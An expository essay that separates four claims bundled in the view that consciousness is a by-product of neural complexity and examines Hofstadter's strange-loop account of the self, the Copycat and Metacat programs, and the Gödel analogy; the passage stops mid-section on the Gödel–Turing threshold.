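# Consciousness as a by-product of neural complexity, and Hofstadter's strange-loop account of the self

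## Four claims in the idea that consciousness is a by-product of a complex brain

The view that consciousness is a by-product of neural complexity belongs to the philosophy of mind but is also common outside it. Its holders think that a brain becomes conscious once its parts interact richly enough, with no further ingredient. Some add that consciousness is a side effect of the brain's work of perceiving, deciding and moving, as heat is a side effect of a running engine. In chapter 22 of *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discusses one form of the idea through a question he often hears: why did brains get consciousness as an extra once they had grown complex enough? He thinks that anyone who asks this wrongly assumes that a very complex brain could lack consciousness. Yet in the same chapter he calls the "I" an illusion and consciousness an "inevitable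 emergent consequence" of a rich enough stock of concepts, and both phrases sound much like the by-product view.

### What "consciousness" means

Consciousness here means having experiences. If a creature is conscious, there is something it is like to be that creature. This wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* calls this perhaps the most common modern sense of a conscious mental state. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, give the blueness of the ocean and the sound of seagulls as examples.

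The word "consciousness" also has other everyday meanings. A doctor who says that a patient has lost consciousness usually means that the patient is no longer awake and responsive. But a person having a nightmare is asleep and is certainly having experiences. Intelligence is also different from experience. A chess program can beat any human player, but few people think it feels anything when it loses a rook.

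Self-awareness is harder to separate from experience. A dog with a burnt paw presumably feels pain even if it never thinks "I am in pain", though some researchers would dispute this. According to higher-order theories, as Sergent and de Vignemont describe them, seeing a tilted line is conscious only if the brain also represents, in effect, that it is seeing a tilted line. They point out that this requirement may be too demanding for infants and for animals with simple nervous systems. "Experience" and "self-awareness" differ in meaning, but it remains an open question whether a creature can have one without the other.

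In chapter 1, Hofstadter treats having a soul, having an "I", having a light on inside and being conscious as more or less interchangeable, and he titles chapter 19 "Consciousness = Thinking". So a reader with Nagel's definition in mind can easily mistake a statement about the self for one about experience.

Researchers mostly learn about people's experience by asking them, and it is uncertain how much of that experience their reports capture. In a 1960 experiment that Sergent and de Vignemont describe, George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When asked for all the letters, people could report about four. But when a tone played after the letters had vanished, its pitch indicating which row to report, they could report the letters in that row. Some philosophers conclude that people experience more than they can report. Others reply that the tone may change what people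 consciously see, even though it plays after the letters are gone.

### Levels, supervenience and causal closure

Three further ideas come up constantly in arguments about the mind and the brain.

A level of description is a choice of what to talk about. Hofstadter's example, in chapter 3, is a traffic jam. A driver who honks at the car in front blames that car for the jam, and in a narrow sense the driver is right, since the car is in the way. A better explanation might be that a baseball game has just ended three miles up the road. Studying engines would not reveal this, although the jam consists only of cars and their drivers. The brain also has many levels of description. In chapter 2, Hofstadter recalls putting a book back on a shelf after looking at its title. One could describe that event as particles colliding, as neurons sending signals down an arm, or as a man deciding against a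 book. People disagree about which of these descriptions gives the real cause.

Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when the higher cannot differ without some difference in the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a painting and a perfect forgery. If the two match in every microscopic detail, they must also match in their arrangement of colours and shapes, so that arrangement supervenes on the microscopic details. The identity of the painter does not supervene on them, because the forgery matches the original exactly but was painted by someone else. Applied to the mind, supervenience means that two people could not differ in what they experience without differing in their brains, or at least somewhere in the physical world. The reverse need not hold, since two people might feel the same pain with slightly different electrical activity in their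 brains.

Supervenience alone does not show which of two things fixes the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on supervenience gives the example of a circle's area and radius, which supervene on each other. Showing that experience supervenes on the brain therefore establishes a pattern but does not explain why it holds.

Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, defines causal closure roughly as the claim that any physical effect that has a sufficient immediate cause has a sufficient immediate *physical* cause. When someone raises an arm, for example, the muscle fibres contract because of electrochemical activity in the nerves, which results from activity in the part of the brain that controls movement. The earlier causes in the chain also appear to be physical. "Sufficient" excludes a physical cause that works only in combination with a nonphysical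 one, and "immediate" excludes one that works through a nonphysical intermediate. For quantum events that happen at random, closure means that physical causes fix the probabilities. Most subjects are not closed in this way. Biological events, for example, can have non-biological causes, such as the meteorite that helped to kill off the dinosaurs.

Closure is an empirical thesis with good support, not a truth of logic, and Papineau's history shows that it does not follow from the conservation of energy alone. Descartes believed that the total of mass times speed stays constant, and under that law a mind could still change the direction of particles if it left their speeds alone. Newton's physics allowed special mental forces. So did the nineteenth-century law of energy conservation, as long as such forces stored and returned energy in the way gravity does. Most scientists turned against mental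 forces because of physiology and molecular biology. Researchers learned a great deal about how cells and brains work, and found no sign of anything beyond ordinary physical forces. Closure still leaves room for nonphysical things that have no physical effects, and on one version of the by-product view, consciousness is one of them.

### The four claims

Someone who calls consciousness a by-product of a complex brain may mean any of the following, and often means several at once.

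1. Consciousness depends on brain activity (the dependence claim).
2. Enough neural complexity guarantees consciousness (the complexity claim).
3. Consciousness came along with other abilities, and natural selection did not favour it for its own sake (the by-product claim).
4. Consciousness has no effects (the no-effects claim, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism).

The dependence claim has the most direct evidence. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, a person sees the two pictures alternate rather than blend. The pictures stay the same, but brain activity changes along with the experience. Evidence also comes from intervening in the brain. The science journalist John Horgan relates in *The Cognitive Scientist* that when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied electric current to the exposed brains of epileptic patients, they had visions and recalled long-forgotten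 scenes from childhood. It is hard to work out *which* brain activity matters, because some of what researchers record may only prepare the way for an experience, or may belong to the act of reporting it, but this hardly weakens the dependence claim. Even a dualist, who thinks experience is nonphysical, can accept that it depends on the brain.

Someone can accept that consciousness depends on the brain without accepting the complexity claim. A watch depends on its gears, but a drawer containing ten times as many gears does not tell the time. Likewise, a sleeper's brain keeps practically all its neurons and connections, while experience stops for long stretches and starts again. A defender of the complexity claim can answer that complexity means how richly the parts are interacting at the moment, which is the better way to understand it. But one can also think that consciousness requires a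 particular kind of organisation. The neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1989 that conscious processing consists in communication across the whole brain, which allows cooperation between specialised areas that would otherwise run automatically. Someone who agrees with Baars accepts that consciousness depends on the brain, but can still deny that a complex brain without such communication would be conscious.

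The by-product claim is about evolutionary history, and the heart is the clearest example. In chapter 2, Hofstadter sketches how hearts began. Some early creatures happened to have cells that contracted rhythmically, and they did well because the contractions moved useful material around their bodies. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped. The thump was a by-product of the pumping, and no animal needed it to survive.

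Even if the complexity claim is true and every sufficiently complex brain is conscious, consciousness need not resemble the thump. Hofstadter compares consciousness to the power of a racing car. A buyer who has ordered a sixteen-cylinder engine cannot sensibly ask how much extra the racing power costs, because the power comes with the engine. He uses the comparison against people who think of consciousness as an optional extra, and it works well against them. But racing power is also the reason anyone buys a sixteen-cylinder engine. A feature can follow inevitably from a design and still be the whole point of it, so consciousness could be inevitable in a complex brain without being a by-product.

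People suspect that consciousness is a by-product because the brain does so much without it. Even in someone wide awake, much of the information the brain processes never enters experience but still influences decisions and behaviour. It is therefore fair to ask what experience is for, and Sergent and de Vignemont count this question among the main mysteries of the subject. The evidence is suggestive at most, because some tasks may need experience even though others do not.

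The by-product claim also does not imply the no-effects claim, although people easily move from the first to the second. The heart's sound is a by-product, since selection did not favour hearts for their sound, but it still has effects. A doctor who hears a murmur through a stethoscope may order a scan that leads to surgery.

A defender of the no-effects claim will object that sound has effects because it is physical, whereas experience is not. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that experience is nonphysical, which evolutionary history can't establish. If that assumption and causal closure are both true, it is hard to see what experience could do in the brain. The problem doesn't arise if experience is brain activity under another description, because experience then moves muscles in the same ordinary way that a hurricane, which is only moving air and water, knocks down houses.

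The no-effects claim does imply the by-product claim. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects survival or reproduction, which are both physical. If experience had no physical effects, selection could never have favoured it. The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because a by-product can have any number of effects.

### Hofstadter's mirage

Hofstadter was born in New York in 1945. His father, Robert, won a Nobel Prize in physics, and his youngest sister, Molly, never learned to speak or to understand language. As a teenager, he read his first books about the brain to try to understand her condition. He took a degree in mathematics at Stanford, then gave up graduate work in the subject and moved to particle physics. He told Horgan that he left that field in disgust after reading a paper that proposed 156 new particles. His doctorate, in 1975, was on electrons in crystals.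 He has spent most of his career at Indiana University, where he and his students build computer models of how people make analogies. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) won a Pulitzer Prize and made him famous, but he came to feel that readers had enjoyed the puzzles, music and wordplay and missed his main aim, to explain how a self can arise from matter that has none. In a 1999 preface he compared the experience to having "shouted a deeply cherished message out into an empty chasm". *I Am a Strange Loop* restates the message at greater length and more personally; a "strange loop" is his name for the self-referring pattern that he takes a self to be. The reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* counted the first book among his favourites but found the second ultimately unconvincing.

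Two lines from Hofstadter's later book show why he is hard to place among the four claims. In the preface he recalls deciding, at sixteen or seventeen, that "what we call 'consciousness' was a kind of mirage", and says it has seemed so to him ever since. In chapter 3, stuck in traffic, he lets his thoughts continue to "push my helpless neurons around". He seems to doubt in the first line that there is anything there to have effects, yet in the second he describes thoughts as acting on neurons.

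The two lines may be compatible. A mirage contains no water, but it is a real pattern of bent light, and a thirsty traveller may walk towards it. But the first line is about consciousness and the second is about thoughts, and a person could accept that thoughts move neurons while denying that the *experience* of thinking moves anything. Which of these views Hofstadter has in mind depends on what he believes an "I" consists of and how a brain comes to have one.

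## How neurons come to form an "I" in Hofstadter's account

Hofstadter builds the "I" out of parts he calls symbols. A person's symbol for the Eiffel Tower, for example, is whatever structure in their brain becomes active when they see the tower or think about it. In chapter 6 of *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter supposes that people have symbols for things like penguins, actions like kicking and relations like "between", and that nearly all of them are dormant at any moment. He leaves open what a symbol would look like under a microscope. Nenu (2022), in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, takes symbols to be bundles of neurons that fire together in particular patterns. On this reading, symbols overlap, have no sharp edges, and can be more or less active.

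### From signals to symbols

Hofstadter distinguishes perceiving from merely receiving. A television camera receives an image by turning light into a grid of coloured dots, which it passes on. In a brain, incoming signals set off other signals along an ever narrower path, which he compares to a funnel, until a handful of symbols become active. In his example, a traveller walks through an airport, and a vast number of tiny events in the traveller's nose might end by activating "sweet" and "smell", "Cinnabon" and "nearby", or "advertising" and "gimmick". The result depends on how hungry the traveller is and what has happened to them in the past, so the same air can lead to quite different perceptions in two people.

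Hofstadter admits that the funnel is a simplification, because signals also run the other way. Someone waiting for a friend at a station half-sees the friend in several strangers because the symbol for the friend is already active and affects how the brain interprets each passing face. Perception results when the two streams of signals converge on one interpretation.

Some animals may manage without symbols. Hofstadter guesses that a mosquito flees a hand as reflexively as a knee jerks under a doctor's hammer, with no concept of a hand or of danger, though he calls the guess subjective. He thinks symbols would do a mosquito more harm than good, because the extra neurons would make it heavier and slower, and it would lose out to its rivals.

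Hofstadter's remark about weight suggests that symbols have a function, although a sentence in chapter 14 seems to support the by-product claim by calling them an "unplanned by-product" of the way bigger brains helped animals to survive. If neurons are as much of a burden as he says, natural selection would hardly have favored bigger brains without some benefit that outweighed it, and sorting the world into food, danger and mates is an obvious one. Symbols therefore look more like the heart's pumping, which is its function, than its thump, which is a by-product. Hofstadter probably means to stress "unplanned", since nobody set out to make meaning appear in brains, but hearts were also unplanned and still have a function.

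### The ant colony

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter calls his symbols active because they activate one another, unlike a letter of the alphabet, which does nothing until somebody reads it. He introduces them in a comic dialogue about an ant colony named Aunt Hillary. An anteater claims to have long conversations with her, although none of her ants understands anything. Each ant only responds to the ants and scent trails around it, but ants form teams, and teams form larger teams. Some teams carry ants of a certain type across the colony and dissolve where those ants are needed. The activity of the highest-level teams reflects events outside the colony, and the colony as a whole can give a sensible answer. In the analogy, the ants are neurons and the highest-level teams are symbols.

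The anteater adds that the same ants once made up a different colony with a different personality. A storm scattered them, and when they regrouped they became Aunt Hillary. In between, there were just as many ants but no colony for the anteater to talk to. Hofstadter uses the story to argue that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not just on how many there are.

### Copycat and Metacat

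Aunt Hillary is fiction, but Hofstadter's research group also wrote programs with a similar design. He and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell developed the best known, Copycat, in the 1980s. It makes analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, it has to work out what *xyz* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*.

Copycat solves such a problem using many small pieces of code called codelets, rather than a central procedure. One codelet might detect that *b* follows *a* in the alphabet, another might mark three letters as a possible group, and a third might break up a group that another codelet has built. The program chooses the next codelet at random, weighting the choice toward more urgent ones.

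The program also contains a network of concepts, such as "successor", "first", "last" and "opposite". A concept becomes more active when codelets find examples of it, and some of its activity spreads to neighbouring concepts. When a concept is active, codelets that look for more examples of it are more likely to run. When "opposite" is active, the program can more easily match "first" in one string with "last" in the other.

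A number called the temperature measures how little order the codelets have found so far. It starts high, so the program chooses almost at random at first. As the codelets build structures that fit together, they lower the temperature, which in turn leads the program to favour whatever already looks promising and helps it finish.

In the *xyz* problem, the obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but this fails because Copycat's alphabet stops at *z*. The temperature rises sharply, the program breaks up some of the structures it has built, and the search becomes more random again. One way out is to replace the last letter with *d*, which gives *xyd*. Another is to notice that *a* begins the alphabet and *z* ends it. If *a* corresponds to *z*, then one string runs forwards from the start of the alphabet and the other runs backwards from the end. "Last letter" then becomes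 "first letter", "successor" becomes "predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*. In Mitchell and Hofstadter's published runs, *xyd* is by far the most frequent answer. The runs that produce *wyz* are much rarer but finish at a lower average temperature, which means that their interpretation of the problem is more coherent.

In Copycat, the idea of reading the alphabet backwards emerges from many small steps, each of which a programmer could trace. No single codelet contains the idea. Hofstadter has this kind of emergence in mind when he talks about brains. Copycat is limited as evidence about brains, though, because its programmers wrote the concepts in by hand. It models how symbols might interact once they exist, but not how neurons could form them.

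Copycat also keeps no record of what it has done, so it can try and fail to find the successor of *z* several times in one run without detecting the repetition. In the 1990s another of Hofstadter's students, James Marshall, wrote a follow-up program, Metacat, to deal with this. Metacat records the main events in its run, and some of its codelets examine that record much as others examine the letters. When a failure recurs, the program can identify the ideas that led to it and avoid them. It also stores each answer with the ideas behind it, so that it can compare answers.

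Metacat thus perceives some of its own activity, in a modest sense of the word. Hofstadter would not conclude that it has much of a self. In chapter 13 he says he will credit a machine with thinking when it can form "limitlessly snowballing categories", but Metacat works only with letters and a fixed set of relations between them.

### Nested concepts and remembered episodes

Human concepts keep accumulating because people can combine concepts into a new one and then use that one as a part of others. A child who has "mother", "father" and the idea of "either/or" can form "parent". "Parent" leads to "grandmother", the mother of a parent, and adding "sister" and "brother" leads to "aunt", "cousin" and eventually "family". Hofstadter also gives the example of a grocery store checkout stand. To understand it fully, one needs "queue", "cashier", "bar code", "credit card", "tabloid newspaper" and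 dozens of other concepts, each with its own parts. Yet most people think of it as a single, rather dull thing. Hofstadter believes that this nesting has no upper limit in humans but a definite one in every other species.

Hofstadter treats a remembered episode as a sort of concept with a date attached. Missing a particular train is a unique event, but it also belongs to the category of near misses, which is why one person's story about a train reminds a friend of a similar experience with an aeroplane. He suspects that dogs have much less of this kind of memory. His dog seems to know the kennel where it stays over Thanksgiving, but may not recall any particular event there. People also store events that they expect, hope for or dread, and others that nearly happened. Hofstadter calls these two collections the "episodic projectory" and the "episodic subjunctory". Both are important for the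 self because much of what people think about themselves concerns what they might do or might have done.

### The self-symbol

An animal that can categorise its surroundings will sooner or later categorise itself, because it is the one thing that is always there. In chapter 6, Hofstadter calls this a "curious side effect" of perception, no more mysterious than pointing a camera at the screen it feeds. He imagines a camera that can never film the screen because it is bolted on top of the television, facing away. A camera on a short lead can film a corner of the screen, which he likens to the slight self-awareness of pets and young children, but only one on a long lead can point straight at the middle.

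Hofstadter's term "side effect" again sounds like the by-product view, but on the next page he says that an animal with rich perception that could not perceive itself would be in danger. A dog that could not tell its own paw from another dog's would soon be in trouble. So on his account, self-perception comes automatically with perception and is useful from the beginning.

In humans, knowledge of one's own body develops into the self-symbol, the brain's symbol for the person whose brain it is. Hofstadter considers it the most complex symbol of all. He thinks it must be spread widely through the brain, because so many memories and other symbols connect to it. Chapter 13 describes how it grows. A baby learns the parts of its body. Rewards and punishments give the child ideas of good and bad, and then of guilt and pride. Other people tell the child that she is shy, funny or spoiled, and she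 comes to see herself that way. When Hofstadter was six, he stood up in class, announced that he could smile just like the film cowboy Hopalong Cassidy, and did so. He barely remembers the class's reaction, but he is sure it helped to shape him.

Hofstadter's account of a basketball shot shows the same process more exactly. A boy throws the ball at the hoop, and countless small events in his fingers, the air and the rim determine whether it goes in. He perceives almost none of these events, only that he missed. After several hundred throws he has a fair idea of how good he is at basketball, which summarizes an enormous number of physical facts very briefly. That idea becomes part of his self-symbol and affects whether he plays again, and therefore what he learns about himself next.

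The process repeats throughout life, and Hofstadter calls the result "locking-in". He gives several reasons why the "I" comes to seem the most real thing there is. What people think about most often seems most real to them, and they think about nothing more often than themselves. This is also why a hangnail can feel more urgent than a collision between two galaxies. The "I" is extremely useful as well, because "I wanted to" explains an action that no one could explain neuron by neuron. Everyone else also uses the word and treats the child as someone who has an "I". Hofstadter adds that even expert knowledge of physics does not weaken this impression.

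*Gödel, Escher, Bach* gives a more inward account of the self. In a passage on pages 387–388 that Nenu quotes, Hofstadter calls the self a subsystem of the brain, a large symbol within which many others interact. This subsystem keeps track of which other symbols are active, so it needs "symbols for symbols" and symbols for what symbols do. A "very important side effect", he writes, is that the subsystem can play the role of a soul. He then suggests that one part of the brain monitoring the rest comes close to what people mean by consciousness. The 1979 book thus emphasizes the brain keeping track of its own thoughts, while the 2007 chapters on the growth of the self emphasize a person finding out who they are from how the world responds. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a person needs some record of their intentions to know whether a throw missed.

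### What makes the loop strange

In chapter 8 of *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter defines a strange loop as an abstract cycle of stages, each a shift from one level of abstraction or structure to another. Each shift feels like a move upwards in a hierarchy, yet the shifts "turn out to give rise to a closed cycle". In the print *Drawing Hands* (1948) by the Dutch artist M. C. Escher, for example, two hands draw each other. Whoever draws seems to belong to a higher level than what is drawn, so going from the left hand to the right hand, which draws it, is a step up. Another such step leads back to the left hand.

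Most feedback loops affect themselves, but nothing in them seems to move up a level. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating when a room cools and switches it off once the room is warm. In audio feedback, a microphone picks up the sound of a loudspeaker and sends it back to the loudspeaker, louder each time, until the system settles into a shriek at its natural frequency.

Hofstadter spends longer on video feedback because the results are much richer. When he pointed a camera at the screen showing its own picture, he saw corridors, spirals and galaxies that he could not have predicted. Once, when he moved his hand in front of the camera, a pulsing pattern kept circulating after he took the hand away. Such a pattern lasts because each pass round the loop reproduces it. These experiments gave him the idea of locking-in and the idea that a loop needs material from outside, since a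 camera that films only a blank screen keeps producing a blank screen. But in chapter 13 he denies that the video loop is a strange one, because it only takes in and puts out dots, without activating any concept.

In a person, the loop passes through symbols. Light and sound activate nerve endings, the signals lead to symbols, and the symbols contribute to the idea of someone with hopes and plans. Each step seems to lead upwards, from matter towards meaning. But that someone also appears to move the arm that throws a ball, and the ball's flight produces the next signals. The highest level seems to control the lowest, on which it depends completely.

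In Chapter 14, Hofstadter gives two conditions for an "I" to form. The first is the ability to think, by which he means having a large enough repertoire of symbols. The second is the inability to perceive one's own neurons. Someone watching a video spiral knows that it consists of dots and isn't tempted to think that it wants anything. But in their own brains, people perceive only hopes and decisions, so they take the "I" to be the place where their actions begin.

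Such a loop need not involve any real paradox. Nenu points out that Escher, who drew both hands, stands outside the cycle in his picture, and that in Hofstadter's view of the brain, the neurons are in Escher's position. They obey ordinary physical laws, and no neuron moves up a level. Hofstadter grants in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that neurons have plenty of loops, but he calls theirs only a "simple" tangle. The tangle that matters is among the symbols. This is why he says in chapter 13 that no surgeon could cut the strange loop out of a brain and lay it on a table like a necklace. The loop is like a shriek of audio feedback, which is present in an auditorium but can't be picked up.

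Hofstadter would accept the claim that consciousness is a by-product of neural complexity only if "complexity" means the richness of a system's concepts. On his view, a network with an enormous number of neurons and connections, and plenty of feedback, would still have no "I" if it had no symbols.

Hofstadter's definition seems circular, because a loop is strange only if its steps feel like upward ones, which apparently requires someone who already has feelings. He could answer that "feels" means only that the brain represents the steps as leading upwards and guides behaviour accordingly. This would remove the circularity, but the definition would then explain less about experience than it seemed to.

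### "Consciousness is thinking"

In chapter 19, Hofstadter says consciousness is "the dance of symbols inside the cranium" or, more briefly, thinking. He compares dormant symbols to books in the remote stacks of a library. Every so often an event causes someone to fetch and open one, and in this comparison consciousness is the constant opening of one book after another.

A sceptic will ask who reads the brain's symbols. Hofstadter replies that if symbols need an inner reader before there is any consciousness, then whatever happens inside that reader needs another reader, and so on forever. He does concede that brains perceive their own symbols, and gives an example. A prospective doctoral student he calls Nicole visited his group and seemed delighted with it, but went to another university. This reminded him of a candidate who had turned down a generous offer of a faculty post, and of a woman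 who had seemed interested in him but wasn't. Eventually the word "jilted" came to him as a description of all three. Something in his brain had surveyed many active symbols and found what they had in common. He says that this something was only more active symbols, which need no separate reader, just as Aunt Hillary, his fictional conscious ant colony, needs no especially clever ant.

Hofstadter's reply is effective against the idea of an inner reader. It gives less support to the claim that the dance of symbols amounts to experience, a claim many philosophers deny. He expects hardened sceptics to find his answer too simple.

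The definition also leaves unclear how much consciousness depends on the self. The Physics World reviewer agrees with Hofstadter that human consciousness depends on being able to think about anything at all, but does not see why self-awareness should be central, since most conscious thought isn't about oneself. A person absorbed in a crossword has many active symbols, but the self-symbol may be barely active. By the definition in chapter 19, that person is fully conscious. In chapter 22, however, Hofstadter writes that "once you've got self, you've got consciousness", which suggests that the self is what matters.

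Hofstadter can reconcile the two by saying that they always occur together. A mind that can think about anything can think about itself, and given the way minds develop, it will. He compares this to a fact about prime numbers. Apart from 2, the primes that are one more than a multiple of four are exactly the primes that are the sum of two squares, although the two properties sound different. For instance, 13 is both 12 + 1 and 4 + 9. Hofstadter likewise uses "self" and "consciousness" interchangeably. He has no proof that they are identical, as mathematicians do for the primes, and presents the identity as the way things look to him.

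### Is the self inevitable, and could anyone build one?

In chapter 22, Hofstadter calls consciousness the "inevitable" result of a sufficiently sophisticated repertoire of categories. He argues that a system with rich enough categories will apply them to itself. Because it can't perceive its own workings at the lowest level, it will treat its self-symbol as the source of its actions. Years of feedback will then lock in the self-symbol, and in his view a system with a self is conscious. He compares this with Gödel's theorem, where sentences that refer to themselves appear in any sufficiently powerful formal system of arithmetic.

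The first step is plausible for animals, which have bodies to look after, but less obviously true of every system with categories. Hofstadter discusses Stanley, a driverless car that crossed a stretch of desert in 2005. He says such a vehicle needs some knowledge of what ditches and mud are to stay out of them. Stanley too was always present in its own surroundings, but its makers gave it little of a self because it could win the race without one. Hofstadter answers that its categories were far too poor. It had no memory of thousands of earlier drives, no hopes for this one, and no thoughts about accidents it had narrowly avoided. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test. Unless Hofstadter can measure the richness of a system's repertoire without looking for a self, he can always say that a system without a self had too poor a repertoire.

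Nenu's more basic objection is that Hofstadter gives no instructions for constructing a self-symbol out of a complex network of neurons, whereas Gödel gave full instructions for constructing his self-referring sentence. In Nenu's view, Hofstadter more or less assumes that a self-symbol exists and then uses the comparison with Gödel to explain its odd properties.

One reply is that a theory can be right about what something does before anyone knows what it is made of. Hofstadter compares symbols with genes, and the history of genetics supports him to some extent. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel worked out that peas inherit their traits through separate factors, almost ninety years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. But Mendel's theory made predictions that anyone with a garden could check, such as three tall plants for every short one in the second generation,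 and it is hard to derive anything so definite from the existence of a self-symbol.

Hofstadter's defenders can also argue that the self-symbol needs no separate explanation. If a brain can form symbols for dogs, friends and checkout stands, it can form one for the person it belongs to in the same way, and this symbol differs only in how often the brain uses it. This seems a good answer as far as it goes, but it still leaves the formation of symbols in general to be explained, and the programs help only a little with that. Copycat starts with concepts that people wrote for it, and Metacat monitors its own processing with tools that Marshall supplied. Neither shows how a network of neurons could form its first concept, or how concepts could begin to nest without limit.

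Hofstadter does not explain exactly what produces a self, and this weakens his claim that a self is inevitable more than it weakens the rest of his account. He may well have described the human self correctly, and much of what he says about how children acquire one is convincing without any neuroscience. But so far he is generalising mainly from human beings, and to know that every sufficiently rich mind must develop a self, he would need to know what produces selves and whether anything could prevent it.

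## The comparison with Gödel's theorem: does self-reference appear at a threshold of complexity?

Hofstadter's belief that a rich enough mind must develop a self comes largely from mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem about *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms by mechanical rules. Russell had designed the system to exclude self-reference, which he blamed for paradoxes. Gödel showed that it still contained sentences that refer to themselves. In the preface to *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter recalls being convinced that the secret of the "I" lay in the parallel between this discovery and the appearance of selves in inanimate matter.

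His argument is an analogy, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. A formal system that can express enough about whole numbers can also, by way of a code, express facts about its own formulas.
2. Such a system therefore contains sentences about themselves, whether or not its designers wanted any.
3. A brain with a rich enough stock of symbols can represent almost anything, much as whole numbers can.
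4. Such a brain will therefore come to represent itself, and so have an "I", whether or not evolution was heading for one.

The statements about formal systems have been proven mathematically, but those about brains rest on a resemblance to such systems. Hofstadter also concludes that the meaning of "I" helps to explain what a brain does, just as the meaning of Gödel's sentence explains a fact about the formal system. Judging either conclusion requires knowing how Gödel's sentence works.

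### Turning formulas into numbers

A formal system has symbols, axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The rules concern only the shapes of the symbols, so a machine can check a proof without using the symbols' meanings. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence, it proves one or the other.

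Gödel gave every string of symbols a number. In chapter 10, Hofstadter supposes that the symbol "0" has the code 2 and "=" has the code 6. To code the formula "0=0", one uses 2, 6 and 2 as exponents for the first three prime numbers and multiplies:

2² × 3⁶ × 5² = 72,900

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number. For example, 2,916 is 2² × 3⁶, so it stands for the fragment "0=".

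Under this code, rules for handling symbols become rules for calculating. The symbol "s", which has the code 1, means "the number after", so "s0" means 1. If one of the system's rules allows an "s" to be put in front of both sides of an equation, it leads from "0=0" to "s0=s0", whose code is 2¹ × 3² × 5⁶ × 7¹ × 11², or 238,218,750. In arithmetic, the same rule turns 72,900, the code of "0=0", into 238,218,750. A whole proof also gets a number, with the codes of its formulas as the exponents. If "0=0" is an axiom, these two formulas form a short proof with the code 2^72,900 × 3^238,218,750, which has more than a hundred million digits but never has to be written out.

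"The number *y* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *x*" is now a statement of arithmetic, just as "*y* is a multiple of *x*" is. Gödel built it up inside the system in a series of 46 definitions. From it he obtained a formula, Prov(*x*), which means that some number *y* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *x*. Checking one candidate for *y* is routine, but the search for one may never end. The rules can lead from long formulas to short ones, so even a short theorem may appear very late in the search.

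### A sentence about its own unprovability

A formula cannot contain its own code number written out in full, because the numeral would be far longer than the formula. Hofstadter compares the task to squeezing an elephant into a matchbox, and points out that the elephant's DNA would fit. In the same way, a formula can contain a short recipe for calculating its own number. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine found a way to do this in English. Take the phrase "makes a clumsy sentence after its own quotation" and write it after its own quotation:

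"makes a clumsy sentence after its own quotation" makes a clumsy sentence after its own quotation.

The sentence describes the result of a small operation on a phrase, and carrying out the operation produces that same sentence. It therefore refers to itself without containing the words "this sentence".

The diagonal lemma is the mathematical version of Quine's trick. Take any formula A(*x*) about an unspecified number *x*. According to the lemma, there is a sentence S such that the system proves

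S ↔ A(⌜S⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ⌜S⌝ is the code number of S. The proof takes four steps.

- Let d(*n*) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code *n* and putting the number *n* in place of its variable. Finding d(*n*) is a mechanical calculation, so the system can express it.
- Form the formula A(d(*x*)), and call its code *k*.
- Put *k* in place of *x*. The result is the sentence A(d(*k*)). Call it S.
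- By definition, d(*k*) is the code of whatever results from putting *k* into the formula with code *k*. That formula is A(d(*x*)), so the result is S. Therefore d(*k*) is the code of S, and S states that A is true of its own code.

Gödel's sentence G comes from choosing "is not provable" as A. With ¬ for "not", the system proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

Suppose the system proved G. Some number would then encode that proof. The system can check this number by a finite calculation, so it would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). But from G and the equivalence it would also prove ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since G states that the system cannot prove G, G is true. On a slightly stronger assumption, for instance that the system proves nothing false about numbers, it cannot prove the negation of G either, so it is incomplete.

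Adding G as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reached the opposite conclusion from Hofstadter. They argued that minds are not machines, because people can see that such sentences are true where a machine cannot prove them.

### Reasoning "upside down"

Mathematicians normally work upwards from axioms. The meaning of the sentence "There are infinitely many perfect numbers" (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) does not reveal whether it is true or whether a particular system can prove it. With Gödel's sentence G, however, one can conclude from its meaning that it will never be proved. In chapter 12, Hofstadter compares this to explorers who photograph a mountain from above and can tell from the summit alone that no route up will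 succeed. He calls it "upside-down reasoning" and credits the meaning of G with a kind of "downward" causal power.

Hofstadter is right that this is a striking way to learn that something is unprovable. But the argument that G is unprovable uses only the system's ability to check proofs and the equivalence between G and the statement that G is unprovable, which follows from the axioms in the ordinary upward direction. The meaning of G makes the reason easy to grasp, but it does not change how the rules work or add to them.

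### Where the threshold lies

In chapter 17, Hofstadter describes a "Gödel–Turing threshold". A machine above it can read a description of any machine, including itself, and imitate what that machine does. He thinks that *Principia Mathematica* crossed the same threshold without its makers noticing, because it captured certain basic facts about whole numbers. Simpler systems show more exactly where the threshold lies.

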